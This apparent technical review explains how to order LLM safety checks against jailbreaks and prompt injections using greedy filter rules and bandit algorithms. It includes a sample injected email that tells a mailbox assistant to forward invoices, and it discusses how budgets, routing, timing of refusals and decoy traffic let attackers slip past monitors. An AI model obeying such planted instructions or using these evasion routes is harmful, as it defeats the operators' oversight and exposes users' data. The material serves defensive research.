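# Learning which AI safety checks to run first when attackers adapt

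## The ordering problem: checks, budgets, feedback and attackers

Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and other services built on large language models (LLMs) usually add automated safety checks. Each check tests one item, either a user's request or the model's draft answer, and returns a verdict on whether it is harmful. Researchers also call a check a "guardrail" or "detector". Any verdict of "harmful" counts as a detection, and a detection on a harmless item is a false positive. Most checks look for one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get help that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping that a model will later process the text and obey them.

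Services tend to have several checks, and running every one on every item takes time and money, so they need a way to decide which checks to run first and which, if any, to skip. An operator can fix the order by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from past detections, moving the checks that have caught a lot toward the front. Learning the order this way is reasonable when traffic doesn't change in response to what the operator does, but an attacker whose requests keep failing at one check can look for wording that gets past it.

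### What a check costs and what it catches

*SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts guardrails against jailbreaks by technique. Rule-based checks search the text for keywords or fixed patterns. Model-based checks mostly use a classifier, a model trained on examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. LLM-based checks, also called LLM judges, ask a large language model for a verdict on the item.

A service might have keyword rules that take 1 millisecond (ms), a classifier that takes 20 ms and an LLM judge that takes 1,500 ms. These times are rounded from those that *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for a rule scanner, a classifier based on the small language model DeBERTa, and a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper tested these three prompt-injection checks on 255 attacks and 195 harmless items.

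| Check | Time in the example | All attacks missed | Tool-misuse attacks missed | Hidden attacks missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1 ms | 65% | 52% | 65% | 27% |
| Classifier | 20 ms | 23% | 0% | 36% | 33% |
| LLM judge | 1,500 ms | 12% | 21% | 14% | 2% |

The judge is the most accurate of the three, but it is 75 times slower than the classifier and misses some attacks that the classifier catches. Of 42 attacks aimed at misusing an assistant's tools, the judge missed nine and the classifier missed none. The judge did better on the 146 hidden attacks, which bury an instruction in a long web page, an email thread or a piece of code. By subtraction, it must have caught at least 33 of these that the classifier missed.

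The exact rates deserve some caution because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and more than half of their harmless items contain instructions, which probably raises the false positive rate. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, although the newer GPT-5.1 did worse on the same test, missing 17% of the attacks. The overlap in what the checks catch matters more for ordering than the rates do. If each slower check caught everything that the faster ones caught, an operator who cared only about catching attacks could run just the best check within its budget.

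Guardrails for robots also vary widely in how long they take. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed six guardrails on household tasks in a simulator. A purely rule-based guardrail added almost no time per task, classifiers that make a single model call added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that rely partly on general-purpose LLMs added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The slowest guardrail was also the strictest. It missed only 7% of the attacks, but it also stopped 91% of the safe instructions, which makes it close to useless as a default.

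An LLM judge can be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. It uses an LLM with 30 billion parameters, and half of the calls finish within about 19 to 25 ms, not counting network delay. The check is this fast because the model produces a single token, allow or block, and reuses the computation for a fixed preamble that makes up about 93% of the input. A service with such a judge has a much easier ordering problem than the three-check service above. The 1,500 ms figure fits a judge that is called through another company's interface and writes a short rationale with its verdict.

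Which check should run first also depends on whether time or money is scarcer. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, priced several checks for jailbreaks. One classifier on ordinary processors took 49 ms and cost $2.77 per million requests. A small neural model on a graphics processor took 24 ms and cost $6.80 per million. An operator would put the neural model first if short of time and second if short of money.

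### Three ways to combine checks

Whether the order of the checks matters, and for what, depends on how the service combines their verdicts into one decision. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarize a new email, and the email contains a polite line asking the reader to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The keyword rules match nothing, the classifier flags the email, and the judge passes it, as GPT-4o passed nine of the 42 tool-misuse attacks.

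In a full sequence, the checks run one after another until one of them blocks. With the rules first, then the classifier, then the judge, the service blocks the email after 21 ms. With the judge first, then the rules, then the classifier, it blocks the same email after 1,521 ms. The order changes the time but doesn't change the verdict or the false positives, because the service blocks whatever any check would flag. A harmless email that no check flags takes 1,521 ms in every order, so a good order saves time only on items the service blocks.

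In a budgeted sequence, the service stops checking when it reaches a limit. Such limits are common in production. Uber's check must approve a request before the assistant starts work and approve the answer before the user gets it, and Pal and colleagues give each call a target of under 100 ms in 90% of cases. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a check that screens prompts before the main model processes them, under explicit limits on delay and false positives. Suppose the three-check service has a budget of 1,500 ms per email and lets the email through when time is up. If the judge goes first, it uses the whole budget, no other check runs and the invoices go out. If the rules and the classifier go first, the service blocks the email after 21 ms.

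Running the fast checks first lets through a hidden attack that only the judge would flag. Once the rules have used 1 ms, 1,499 ms remain, which is too little for the judge to run. The operator of this service must choose between the judge alone and the two fast checks together, and that choice determines which attacks get through.

A budget also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI agent proposes an action, a check returns feedback, and the agent revises until the check permits the action or the budget for checks and revisions runs out. If the budget runs out, the system returns an outcome that the operator configured beforehand. Letting the item through helps attackers, while refusing it also blocks legitimate users. If the three-check service refused every email that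 had not passed all three checks within 1,500 ms, it would refuse all email, since three passes take 1,521 ms. Uber refuses outright in one narrow case, when a prompt exceeds a length limit. These prompts, about 2% of its traffic, never reach the check.

In a routed sequence, early results or a separate program decide which checks run. GuardChain, a pipeline built by Majhi and colleagues, has three stages: fixed patterns, then a classifier on ordinary processors, then a neural model on a graphics processor. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it to the next. The classifier scores prompts from 0 to 1, and the pipeline blocks those above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to the neural model. An early stage can therefore let an attack through before later checks run, which cannot happen in a full sequence. If the mailbox assistant worked this way, the order of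 its checks would change the outcome even without a time limit. With the judge first, a confident "harmless" would release the email, and the classifier that would have caught it would never run. With the classifier first, the service would block the email after 20 ms.

The same danger exists when the fast check runs first. Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on 3,196 attacks from five collections excluded from the classifier's training data. The classifier confidently labeled 2,307 of them (72%) harmless, so they never reached the last stage. Run alone on the same test, the last stage caught 97.5%. That figure may be too high, since the neural model seems to have trained on a broader mix that could include some of the five collections. This would not affect the 72% figure.

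A router can also choose checks before any of them has run. Zhang and colleagues' system, SCOUT, keeps a bank of 400 reference inputs and a record of how each check behaved on each one. It retrieves the ten references most similar to a new input, and a small language model uses them to predict which fast checks will be right this time. Those checks run in parallel and vote. SCOUT calls the judge only when the vote is too close or when it predicts that none of the fast checks will be right. Suppose that SCOUT wrongly drops the classifier for the invoice email and keeps only the keyword rules. If the rules vote "harmless", the email passes without a call to the judge, because a single vote can't be close.

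### What a learner sees

A learner that sets the order of checks from experience faces a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and must repeatedly choose which one to play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the problem as repeatedly allocating a resource to one of several actions, each of which yields an observable payoff. Here the actions are the checks, or the six possible orders of three checks. The payoff, or reward, might be one point for each detection, perhaps with a deduction for time.

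The gambler learns only about the machine they play. Always playing the machine with the best record so far is called exploitation. Playing another machine to learn more about it is called exploration, and the coin might have earned more elsewhere. For the three-check service, exploration could mean running the judge first on some emails even though the classifier has the better record. On a tight budget, those emails go without the classifier.

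Regret measures how well a learner handles this trade-off. Suppose that the service can afford one check per email and that the learner, switching among the three, collects 30 detections over 1,000 emails. Had it run the classifier on all 1,000, it would have collected 42. Its regret is 12. In general, if X(i, t) is the reward that option i would have paid in round t, and I(t) is the option that the learner picked, then after n rounds

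regret = max over i of [X(i, 1) + … + X(i, n)] − [X(I(1), 1) + … + X(I(n), n)].

Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best single option in hindsight. Theorists consider a learner successful when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The learner cannot calculate its own regret because it never observes the rewards the other options would have given.

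*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) contrasts full feedback, where the learner observes the loss of every option in every round, with bandit feedback, where it observes only the loss of the option it chose. A service that runs checks in sequence falls between the two, because it gets a verdict from each check that ran and none from the others. When the rules and the classifier run first, the log for the invoice email shows no detection by the rules, a detection by the classifier, and a blank for the judge, so the service doesn't learn that the judge would have passed the email.

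The log also doesn't show whether an email that passed all three checks was harmless or was an attack that all three missed. Some detections are false positives, and a reward of one point per detection rewards those too. For this reason, Pal and colleagues warn that the rates at which a check allows and blocks traffic are not estimates of its error rates, which require examples with known labels or a sample that somebody has reviewed independently.

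### Attackers who do and do not react

In the simplest bandit problem, each slot machine has fixed odds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also consider a rigged casino, where the owner can set each machine's payoff to any value in every round. An owner whose settings do not depend on what the gambler does is an oblivious adversary, while one who watches the gambler and adjusts is non-oblivious or, more commonly, adaptive.

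Under the definition in *Online Learning* (2019), an oblivious adversary must fix its whole sequence before play begins, but it may know the learner's algorithm and choose the worst possible sequence for it. It cannot respond to the learner's random choices during play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries therefore matters only when the learner randomises, because anyone who knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate it beforehand and prepare a sequence just as damaging as one chosen during play.

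Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, formally distinguish adaptive adversaries from oblivious ones. The learner's loss in round t can depend on all its choices so far, x(1), …, x(t), if the adversary is adaptive, but only on x(t) if it is oblivious. This matters for regret, which compares the learner's choices with alternatives while holding the adversary's moves fixed, even though an adaptive adversary would have responded differently to different choices.

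For the mailbox assistant, an oblivious attacker might send 10,000 ready-made emails from a list and never look at the results. An adaptive attacker sends one, checks whether the invoices arrive, and rewrites the next email accordingly. Pal and colleagues assume that an attacker can send as many queries as they like and read every response, but can't see the system's internals. That access is enough to adapt. The attacker may learn more from response times. If they can time the three-check service's refusals, a refusal after 21 ms suggests that the classifier is the check to get around.

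Attackers can also adapt to one part of a system and ignore another. Some of the attacks that Wang and colleagues ran wrap a harmful instruction in ready-made text. Another, RoboPAIR, has an LLM rewrite the prompt over ten rounds in response to the target's answers. RoboPAIR adapts to the model that plans the robot's actions but apparently not to the guardrail, so for the checks it is much closer to an oblivious attack than one would expect from ten rounds of rewriting. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test SCOUT against attackers who adapt to the router.

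### The question and four answers

A service can order or select its checks in several ways when attackers may respond to the choice. One is to run first the checks that have recently caught the most relative to the resources they use, and re-rank them as detections accumulate. Another is to learn from detections with adversarial bandit algorithms, which randomise their choices and do not assume that future attacks will resemble past ones. A third, from work on auditing and intrusion detection, is to compute a randomised schedule from a model of the attacker's options and commit to it in advance, on the assumption that the attacker will learn the probabilities and respond. Most work on monitoring language models sets the rule using tests on labelled examples rather than live detections.

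## First view: run first the checks that detect most per unit of cost

The simplest way to learn an order is to record how often each check blocks something, divide by the time the check takes, and run the checks from the highest ratio to the lowest. Database researchers worked out this rule long before language models needed safety checks. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) studies systems that pass a continuous stream of records, such as reports on network traffic, through a series of filters. Each filter either drops a record or passes it to the next filter. The filters are commutative, meaning that the same records survive in any order, so the order changes only the time spent. The same is true of safety checks in a full sequence, so ordering them is the same problem.

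The rule needs no labelled attacks and no model of what attackers want. It uses data the service already produces, plus a small amount of extra checking, and a guarantee limits how far its order can be from the best one.

### The expected cost of an order

Let t(i) be the average time that the check in position i takes, and let d(i) be the probability that it blocks an item that all the earlier checks have passed. The expected time per item is then

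cost = t(1) + [1 − d(1)] × t(2) + [1 − d(1)] × [1 − d(2)] × t(3) + …

Each check runs only on the items that earlier checks didn't block, so an early check that blocks many items reduces the time spent on all the later ones.

If checks block items independently of one another, comparing two neighbours is enough to find the best order. Suppose that check A costs t(A) per item and blocks a share p(A) of items, while check B costs t(B) and blocks a share p(B). For each item that reaches the pair, the average cost is t(A) + [1 − p(A)] × t(B) with A first and t(B) + [1 − p(B)] × t(A) with B first. A should therefore go first when p(A)/t(A) is larger than p(B)/t(B). Any order that departs from this ranking has two neighbours worth swapping. *Cost-aware Cascading Bandits* (Zhou, Gan and colleagues, 2018) proves its own ranking result by the same swapping argument.

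Real checks overlap, so a check's overall block probability can be a poor guide to its place in the order. The greedy rule of Babu and colleagues therefore uses conditional probabilities. The check with the highest ratio of block probability to time goes first. The ratios for the remaining checks are then recalculated using only the items that the first check passes, and the check with the highest ratio goes second. This continues until every check has a place.

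Babu and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight numbers arriving in a stream: 1, 2, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 4. Each of four filters has a list and drops any number not on it. Each look-up, or "probe", takes the same amount of time.

| Filter | Numbers on its list | Arriving numbers it would drop |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 5 |
| F2 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4, 5, 4 |
| F3 | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 2, 4 |
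| F4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 4 |

Running the filters in numerical order takes 20 probes. Ranking them by overall record gives F3, F2, F4, F1, which takes 18. The greedy order is F3, F1, F2, F4, which takes 16, the fewest possible. F1 has the worst overall record, but it comes second because after F3 has dropped the 2s and the 4s, only the 7 and the 5 are left to drop. F1 drops both, while F2 and F4 drop only the 5.

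The two 1s pass every filter, so they take four probes each, or eight in total, in any order. The order affects only the other six numbers, which take 12, 10 and 8 probes under the three orders.

Ignoring overlap can be much worse than wasting two probes. Babu and colleagues describe a set of filters in which all but one are identical. Each identical filter drops the same 51% of the stream, and the odd one out drops the other 49%. A ranking by overall record puts the odd one last, so nearly half of the items go through every duplicate before reaching it. With ten filters, that averages 5.4 filter runs per item, against 1.5 for the greedy order. A service that had bought several similar jailbreak classifiers could easily have this problem.

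### How far from the best order the greedy rule can be

When checks overlap, finding the exact best order is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case as the number of checks grows. Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2005), in *The Pipelined Set Cover Problem*, restate the task as a covering problem. Each check "covers" the items it would block, and covered items skip the remaining checks. The aim is to cover items at the lowest cost. The same mathematics applies to other tasks, such as ordering diagnostic tests to identify a disease at low cost (*Adaptive Submodularity*, 2010).

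For this problem, the greedy order takes at most four times as much total time as the best order. Suppose that at some stage R blockable items remain, and the next check in the greedy order takes t milliseconds per item and removes X of them. The greedy rule chose that check because no other check removes more of those R items per millisecond. The greedy order spends tR milliseconds on this stage, or tR/X for each item removed. If the best order spends half that long, tR/(2X) milliseconds, on each item, it can remove at most half of the R items, so at least half remain. Adding up over the stages, the best order's total time is at least a quarter of the greedy total, because both the time and the number of remaining items are halved in the comparison.

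The factor of 4 is a limit for very long lists of checks. Babu and colleagues put the bound at 2.35 for 20 filters and 2.8 for 200, and in their experiments the greedy order was usually the best. A service with three checks can calculate the cost of all six orders and pick the lowest, so it doesn't need the theorem. It still needs good estimates of the conditional probabilities, which are harder to get than they seem.

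### Keeping the order up to date

The log is complete for an item that passes every check, but when the first check blocks an item, the others don't run, so the log doesn't show which of them would also have blocked it. Babu and colleagues collect some of the missing results with profiling runs. Their algorithm, A-Greedy, picks each dropped item with a small probability, 1% in most of their tests, and runs the remaining filters on it anyway. It then stores a row of ones and zeros showing which filters would have dropped the item, along with the time each one took.

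The rows go into a sliding window that holds, for example, the latest 1,000. Old rows drop out, so old traffic stops influencing the order. Eight filters have 1,024 conditional probabilities among them, far too many to track separately. Because the window stores whole rows, A-Greedy can compute any of these probabilities when needed, and it needs only 35 to test whether the current order still follows the greedy rule.

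A second component checks for violations, where a later filter now has a better ratio than the one ahead of it. In the small example, suppose the numbers 3 and 6 arrive next and the window keeps the last six dropped numbers: 7, 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6. F4 would have dropped four of these and F3 only three, so F4 moves to first place. That changes which numbers reach the other filters, so the algorithm recalculates the later positions using only the 7 and the 2, which F4 passes. The new order is F4, F3, F1, F2. To avoid repeatedly swapping two nearly equal filters, A-Greedy reorders only when the earlier filter's ratio falls below some fraction of the later filter's ratio, 0.9 in the tests. This weakens the guarantee slightly, from 4 to 4 divided by that fraction, or about 4.4.

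The guarantee applies only once the traffic has settled down. Until then, how well the algorithm does depends on how quickly it adapts, and Babu and colleagues found that fast adaptation, reliable convergence to a good order and low overhead pull against one another. They compared A-Greedy with three cheaper variants, using artificial filters that each dropped half of the records by default:

- Sweep profiles one filter at a time. It reached the same order as A-Greedy when traffic was stable, but took longer to notice changes.
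- LocalSwaps compares only neighbouring filters. It was cheap and usually found the greedy order, but could get stuck in a bad one.
- Independent ignores overlap. It adapted quickly, though almost always to a more expensive order.

A-Greedy spent under 1% of its running time on profiling runs with three filters and 1% profiling, and 13% with eight filters and 5% profiling. When the researchers made four of the eight filters take 100 times as long to run as the rest, total overhead rose to around 25%. A-Greedy finished the work sooner than Sweep when the filters' drop rates changed every 100,000 records, but Sweep finished sooner when they changed every million, because its overhead was lower.

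These were synthetic tests on a 2004 computer, but newer systems still use the idea. *Velox* describes an engine at Meta that reorders filters while a query is running, and the open-source library Vortex tracks how often each condition matches and reorders the conditions to save work. Meta's *Aria Presto* reports that a prototype used about 20% less processor time, but the prototype combined adaptive filter ordering with other changes to how the system reads data, so the share due to ordering alone is unknown.

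Safety traffic would need different settings. If a service blocks 3% of its emails and profiles 1% of those, filling a window of 1,000 rows takes about 3.4 million emails. An attack could begin and end before it showed up in the window. Profiling every blocked email would cut the number to about 34,000, but every check would then run on every email, so a good order would no longer save any computing time. Users still would not have to wait for the profiling, because the service can refuse an email first and finish profiling it afterwards.

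### Bandit algorithms find the same order

Bandit algorithms offer a second way to reach the same ranking. Unlike A-Greedy, they sometimes run a check early to learn about it. This guards against a lucky start, after which a learner that always follows its current averages can settle on a poor option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows this in a simulation with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the worst option succeeds on its first two tries, a greedy learner keeps choosing it because its estimated success rate is higher than the default 50% estimate for the untried options.

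One remedy is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which ranks each option by an optimistic estimate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a standard version called UCB1. In round t, it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / number of times tried).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for options with few trials and shrinks as data come in. Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* shows that the resulting regret after n rounds is at most (8K/Δ) × ln n + 5K, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the best option's average reward and the next best. Because ln n grows much more slowly than n, the average regret per round approaches zero as n grows.

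The bonus works poorly when detections are rare, as they are in ordinary safety traffic. After a check has run on all of the first 10,000 emails, its bonus is still about 4 percentage points, or about four times a block rate of 1%. The bonus falls to 1 point only after about 250,000 emails.

Thompson sampling handles rare events better. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and acts as if the drawn values were true. When outcomes are either success or failure, each distribution is a beta distribution with two parameters, which typically both start at 1. A success adds one to the first parameter and a failure adds one to the second. To order checks, the algorithm would draw a block rate for each check, divide it by the check's time, and sort the results from highest to lowest. A check that has blocked 100 emails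 out of 10,000 would nearly always get a drawn rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, so it would rarely lose its place by chance.

Thompson sampling also explores sensibly, because it picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is the best, given the data. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of five. The algorithm picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time, and the second almost never.

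Neither algorithm, in its basic form, takes into account that the checks run in sequence. Either could treat each complete order as one option, but eight checks have 40,320 orders. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm that uses the sequence. The algorithm was designed for web search, where a user reads down a list of results and clicks on the first attractive one. The click shows that the user found the results above it unattractive, but gives no information about those below. A log of safety checks has the same form, with a detection in place of the click. The algorithm keeps a separate UCB for each result, updates it when a user examines that result, and lists the results with the highest UCBs.

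In Kveton and colleagues' model, the learner earns one point if the user clicks on anything, so the order of the list affects what the learner observes but not the reward. They tried listing the chosen results from least to most promising, and in one test with lists of eight this cut regret from 575 to 181, probably because users then gave more feedback on doubtful results. *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Cascading Bandits* (Chueng, Zhong and Tan, 2018) extends the approach to Thompson sampling under the same reward.

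When a safety service runs every check until one blocks, the order matters only because of time, so the service needs a version with costs. In the version by Zhou and colleagues, the learner gains one point for a detection and loses the cost of each check it runs. If the rates and costs were all known, the best policy would be to rank the checks by detection rate divided by cost, the same ratio as in the greedy rule for independent checks. Since they aren't, the learner ranks by an optimistic estimate of the rate divided by an optimistic estimate of the cost.

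The regret from putting worthwhile checks in the wrong order stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs. *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations* (Kaluguri and Karamchandani, 2026) likewise finds that regret stops growing when the list includes every available check. Most emails pass every check, so a service that runs the full sequence keeps testing all of them, including the last one. It therefore explores without having to plan for it, which mostly removes the danger of getting stuck after a lucky start.

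These models fit safety checks less well in two ways. The first problem is that Zhou and colleagues' policy leaves out any check whose expected benefit is smaller than its cost. If a judge takes 1,500 ms and blocks 1% of emails, an operator who values a detection at less than 150 seconds of running time would drop the judge, and the service would no longer run the full sequence. The second problem is false positives. Kaluguri and Karamchandani count only correct detections as successes, and a false alarm ends the search with no reward. They show that with both false positives and costs, no score calculated for each check separately can, in general, pick the best list or order. Their algorithm compares whole lists instead. This second problem does not affect a service that runs the full sequence and orders it only to save time, because the sequence blocks the same harmless emails in any order.

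Unlike adversarial algorithms such as Exp3, all of these algorithms assume that each check's detection rate stays fixed. The cascading models also assume that the checks are independent. A-Greedy uses profiling runs to avoid that assumption, which is a good reason to prefer it for checks that overlap as much as those in the three-check service. The newest work no longer uses a single order for all traffic. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) describes a learner that decides for each input which language models to query and when to stop, without knowing their costs or output quality in advance.

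### How much time a good order saves

Take the three-check service again, with its running times of 1, 20 and 1,500 ms. Suppose that the checks are independent and that each blocks 1% of the emails it sees. With the fastest check first, the expected time per email is

1 + 0.99 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 1,500 ≈ 1,491 ms.

The table gives the result for all six orders, and for a second case in which each check blocks 30%.

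| Order | Each check blocks 1% | Each check blocks 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, classifier, judge | 1,491 ms | 750 ms |
| Classifier, rules, judge | 1,491 ms | 756 ms |
| Rules, judge, classifier | 1,506 ms | 1,061 ms |
| Classifier, judge, rules | 1,506 ms | 1,070 ms |
| Judge, rules, classifier | 1,521 ms | 1,511 ms |
| Judge, classifier, rules | 1,521 ms | 1,514 ms |

At 1%, the best order saves 30 ms over the worst, or about 2%. At 30%, it halves the time. The saving is small at 1% because about 97% of emails pass all three checks, and each of those takes 1,521 ms whatever the order. They account for 1,476 of the 1,491 ms. Babu and colleagues also found in their experiments that the order made little difference when filters dropped very few records. Most of what people send to a chatbot is harmless, whereas database filters often discard most of the records they process.

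A 2% saving may still matter to a company that spends a great deal on LLM judges, but this service would hardly need a learning algorithm to get it. Anyone who knew the three running times could write down a nearly perfect order on the first day. The judge is 75 times slower than the classifier, so it should run first only if it blocks more than 75 times as large a share of the emails that reach the pair. If the classifier blocked even 1.4% of them, the judge would have to block more than 100% to go ahead of it. Observed detections matter more when checks have similar running times, as with the two jailbreak classifiers that Majhi and colleagues timed at 24 and 49 ms, or when so many checks overlap that an operator can't guess which ones duplicate each other.

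The service could also run all the checks at the same time. A harmless email would then take 1,500 ms instead of 1,521, and there would be no order to choose. The service would no longer save computation by skipping the remaining checks on blocked emails, but at a 1% block rate those savings are small.

### What an attacker gains by shifting the order

The obvious objection is that attackers supply part of the data. Ordering helps most at a block rate of 30% per check, but a rate that high would probably mean that the service was under a flood of attacks, and whoever sends the flood also decides which checks fire. An attacker could move a check up the order by sending decoys, which are requests designed to trigger that check. Or they could keep changing the pattern of attacks, so that the traffic never settles and the guarantee never applies.

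In a full sequence, none of this gets an attack through, because the order never changes the verdict. The table above shows everything the attacker can gain. At ordinary block rates, pushing the learner from the best order to the worst adds 30 ms of computing per email. In the flood it adds 764 ms per email, which is a substantial increase. The extra time is spent on emails that the service then blocks, so people whose legitimate emails pass notice nothing unless the extra work overloads the servers.

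This reply is strong, but it relies on the checks running until one blocks. Under a budget of 1,500 ms per email, the same rule would put the two fast checks first, so the judge would not run and the hidden attacks that only it can recognise would be missed. The log would show no sign of these attacks, and neither would profiling runs, which cover only blocked emails.

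## Second view: learn with algorithms that assume an adversary

When the budget fits either the judge or the two fast checks, the greedy rule settles on the fast pair and keeps choosing it as long as it keeps detecting things. Adversarial bandit algorithms instead choose at random, shifting probability toward options that have worked while keeping every option's probability above zero.

The argument for adversarial bandit algorithms is that they assume little. Their guarantees hold for any sequence of emails, including one designed to defeat the algorithm. UCB1 and Thompson sampling need fixed detection rates and A-Greedy needs settled traffic, and an attacker can disrupt both.

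### Why a predictable learner fails

Suppose an attacker has a stock of emails with hidden attacks that only the judge flags, and another with tool-misuse attacks that only the classifier flags. If the service follows a deterministic rule that the attacker knows, the attacker can work out which option the service will run on each email and send the kind that this option misses. If the attacker sends 1,000 attacks this way, the service catches none of them.

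On each of those emails, the option that didn't run would have caught the attack. The two options would have caught 1,000 between them, so the better one would have caught at least 500. The regret is therefore at least half the number of attacks, however long the game lasts and whichever deterministic rule is used. UCB1 is deterministic apart from ties, so it has this weakness too.

Tossing a fair coin for each email removes the problem. Even if the attacker knows the coin is fair, they must send each email before the coin lands, so the service catches about 500 of the 1,000 whichever kind they send. But a fair coin's odds stay even when one option is catching more attacks. If 800 of the attacks are hidden ones, the service would have caught 800 by using the judge alone, but still catches only about 500 with the coin. It needs to choose at random with odds that favor the better option, without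 becoming predictable.

### Exp3 step by step

The standard algorithm of this kind is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse without any statistical assumptions about the rewards. Exp3 keeps a weight w(i) for each of K options, starting at 1, and repeats four steps:

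1. Turn the weights into probabilities: p(i) = (1 − γ) × w(i) / (sum of all weights) + γ/K. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much uniform exploration to mix in.
2. Draw one option at random with these probabilities and run it.
3. Observe its reward x, between 0 and 1, and record an estimated reward of x/p(i). Every other option gets an estimate of zero.
4. Multiply the weight of the option that ran by exp(γ × estimated reward / K).

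Step 3 divides by p(i) because an option that runs more often would otherwise be credited with more detections just for running more often. A check that runs on a tenth of the emails catches only about a tenth of what it would catch if it ran on all of them, so each of its detections counts ten times. The estimate is x/p(i) with probability p(i) and zero otherwise, so its average is exactly x.

The mixing in step 1 gives every option a probability of at least γ/K. Without this minimum, as Auer and colleagues explain, the algorithm might stop trying an option with poor early rewards, even if that option later became good. The minimum also means that no estimate is above K/γ, so a single detection can multiply a weight by at most e, or about 2.7.

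Here are three rounds for the mailbox assistant. The two options are the judge and the fast pair, and γ = 0.2. A correct detection earns one point.

| Round | Email | Chance of judge / fast pair | Option drawn | Verdict | Estimated reward | New weights, judge / fast pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden attack | 50% / 50% | Judge | Flags | 1/0.50 = 2 | 1.22 / 1 |
| 2 | Invoice email | 54% / 46% | Judge | Passes | 0 | 1.22 / 1 |
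| 3 | Invoice email | 54% / 46% | Fast pair | Flags | 1/0.46 = 2.17 | 1.22 / 1.24 |

In round 1, the judge's weight grows to exp(0.2 × 2/2) = 1.22, which raises its probability to 0.8 × 1.22/2.22 + 0.1 = 0.54. In round 2, the judge passes the invoice email and the weights don't change, because a missed attack gives the algorithm the same feedback as a harmless email. In round 3, the classifier catches the same email. Each option now has one detection, but the fast pair's probability is slightly higher, at 50.3%, because it was less likely to run when it made its detection.

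Only detections change the weights, so harmless email that isn't flagged has no effect on them, no matter how much arrives. A false positive changes them just as a real catch would, unless somebody corrects the reward. The algorithm also never stops exploring, so with γ = 0.2 and two options, each option gets at least 10% of emails, however clear the evidence has become.

### What the guarantee is worth in numbers

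Let G be the total reward of the best single option. Auer and colleagues prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most

1.72 × γ × G + (K ln K)/γ.

The first term grows with γ because exploration uses up rounds. The second shrinks with γ, since a small γ makes the algorithm learn slowly. Choosing γ to balance the two gives

expected regret ≤ 2.63 × √(g K ln K),

where g is any number that the operator can be sure is at least as large as G. For safety checks, with one point per correct detection, g is a ceiling on how many attacks the best single check would catch.

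An operator often has no such ceiling. A variant called Exp3.1 starts with a low guess and restarts Exp3 with a guess four times as large whenever the estimated rewards outgrow it. This weakens the guarantee considerably, as the table shows for five checks.

| Attacks the best check would catch | Extra misses allowed, ceiling known | Extra misses allowed, ceiling unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | more than 100 |
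| 10,000 | 746 | about 3,060 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,460 | about 29,900 |

With 100 catchable attacks, Exp3's guarantee is only slightly better than that of choosing checks at random. A service that picked one of the five checks at random for each email would catch, on average, at least a fifth of what the best check catches, so it would miss at most 80 more attacks. Exp3's guarantee lowers that limit by five. With fewer than about 56 catchable attacks, the bound is larger than the number of attacks. At 10,000 the guarantee starts to be useful, although it allows 746 extra misses, which is tolerable for spam but not where a single successful attack does serious damage.

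These figures are also averages over the algorithm's random draws, and a service gets only one run. Options that rarely run produce a few very large estimates, so results vary widely from run to run. Auer and colleagues calculate that the regret in a single run might be as large as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, while the average grows only with √T. To address this, their Exp3.P algorithm adds a bonus for options that have run rarely, and its regret bound holds with whatever probability the operator chooses. For five checks, 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the bound is about 5,100, or half of the total reward available.

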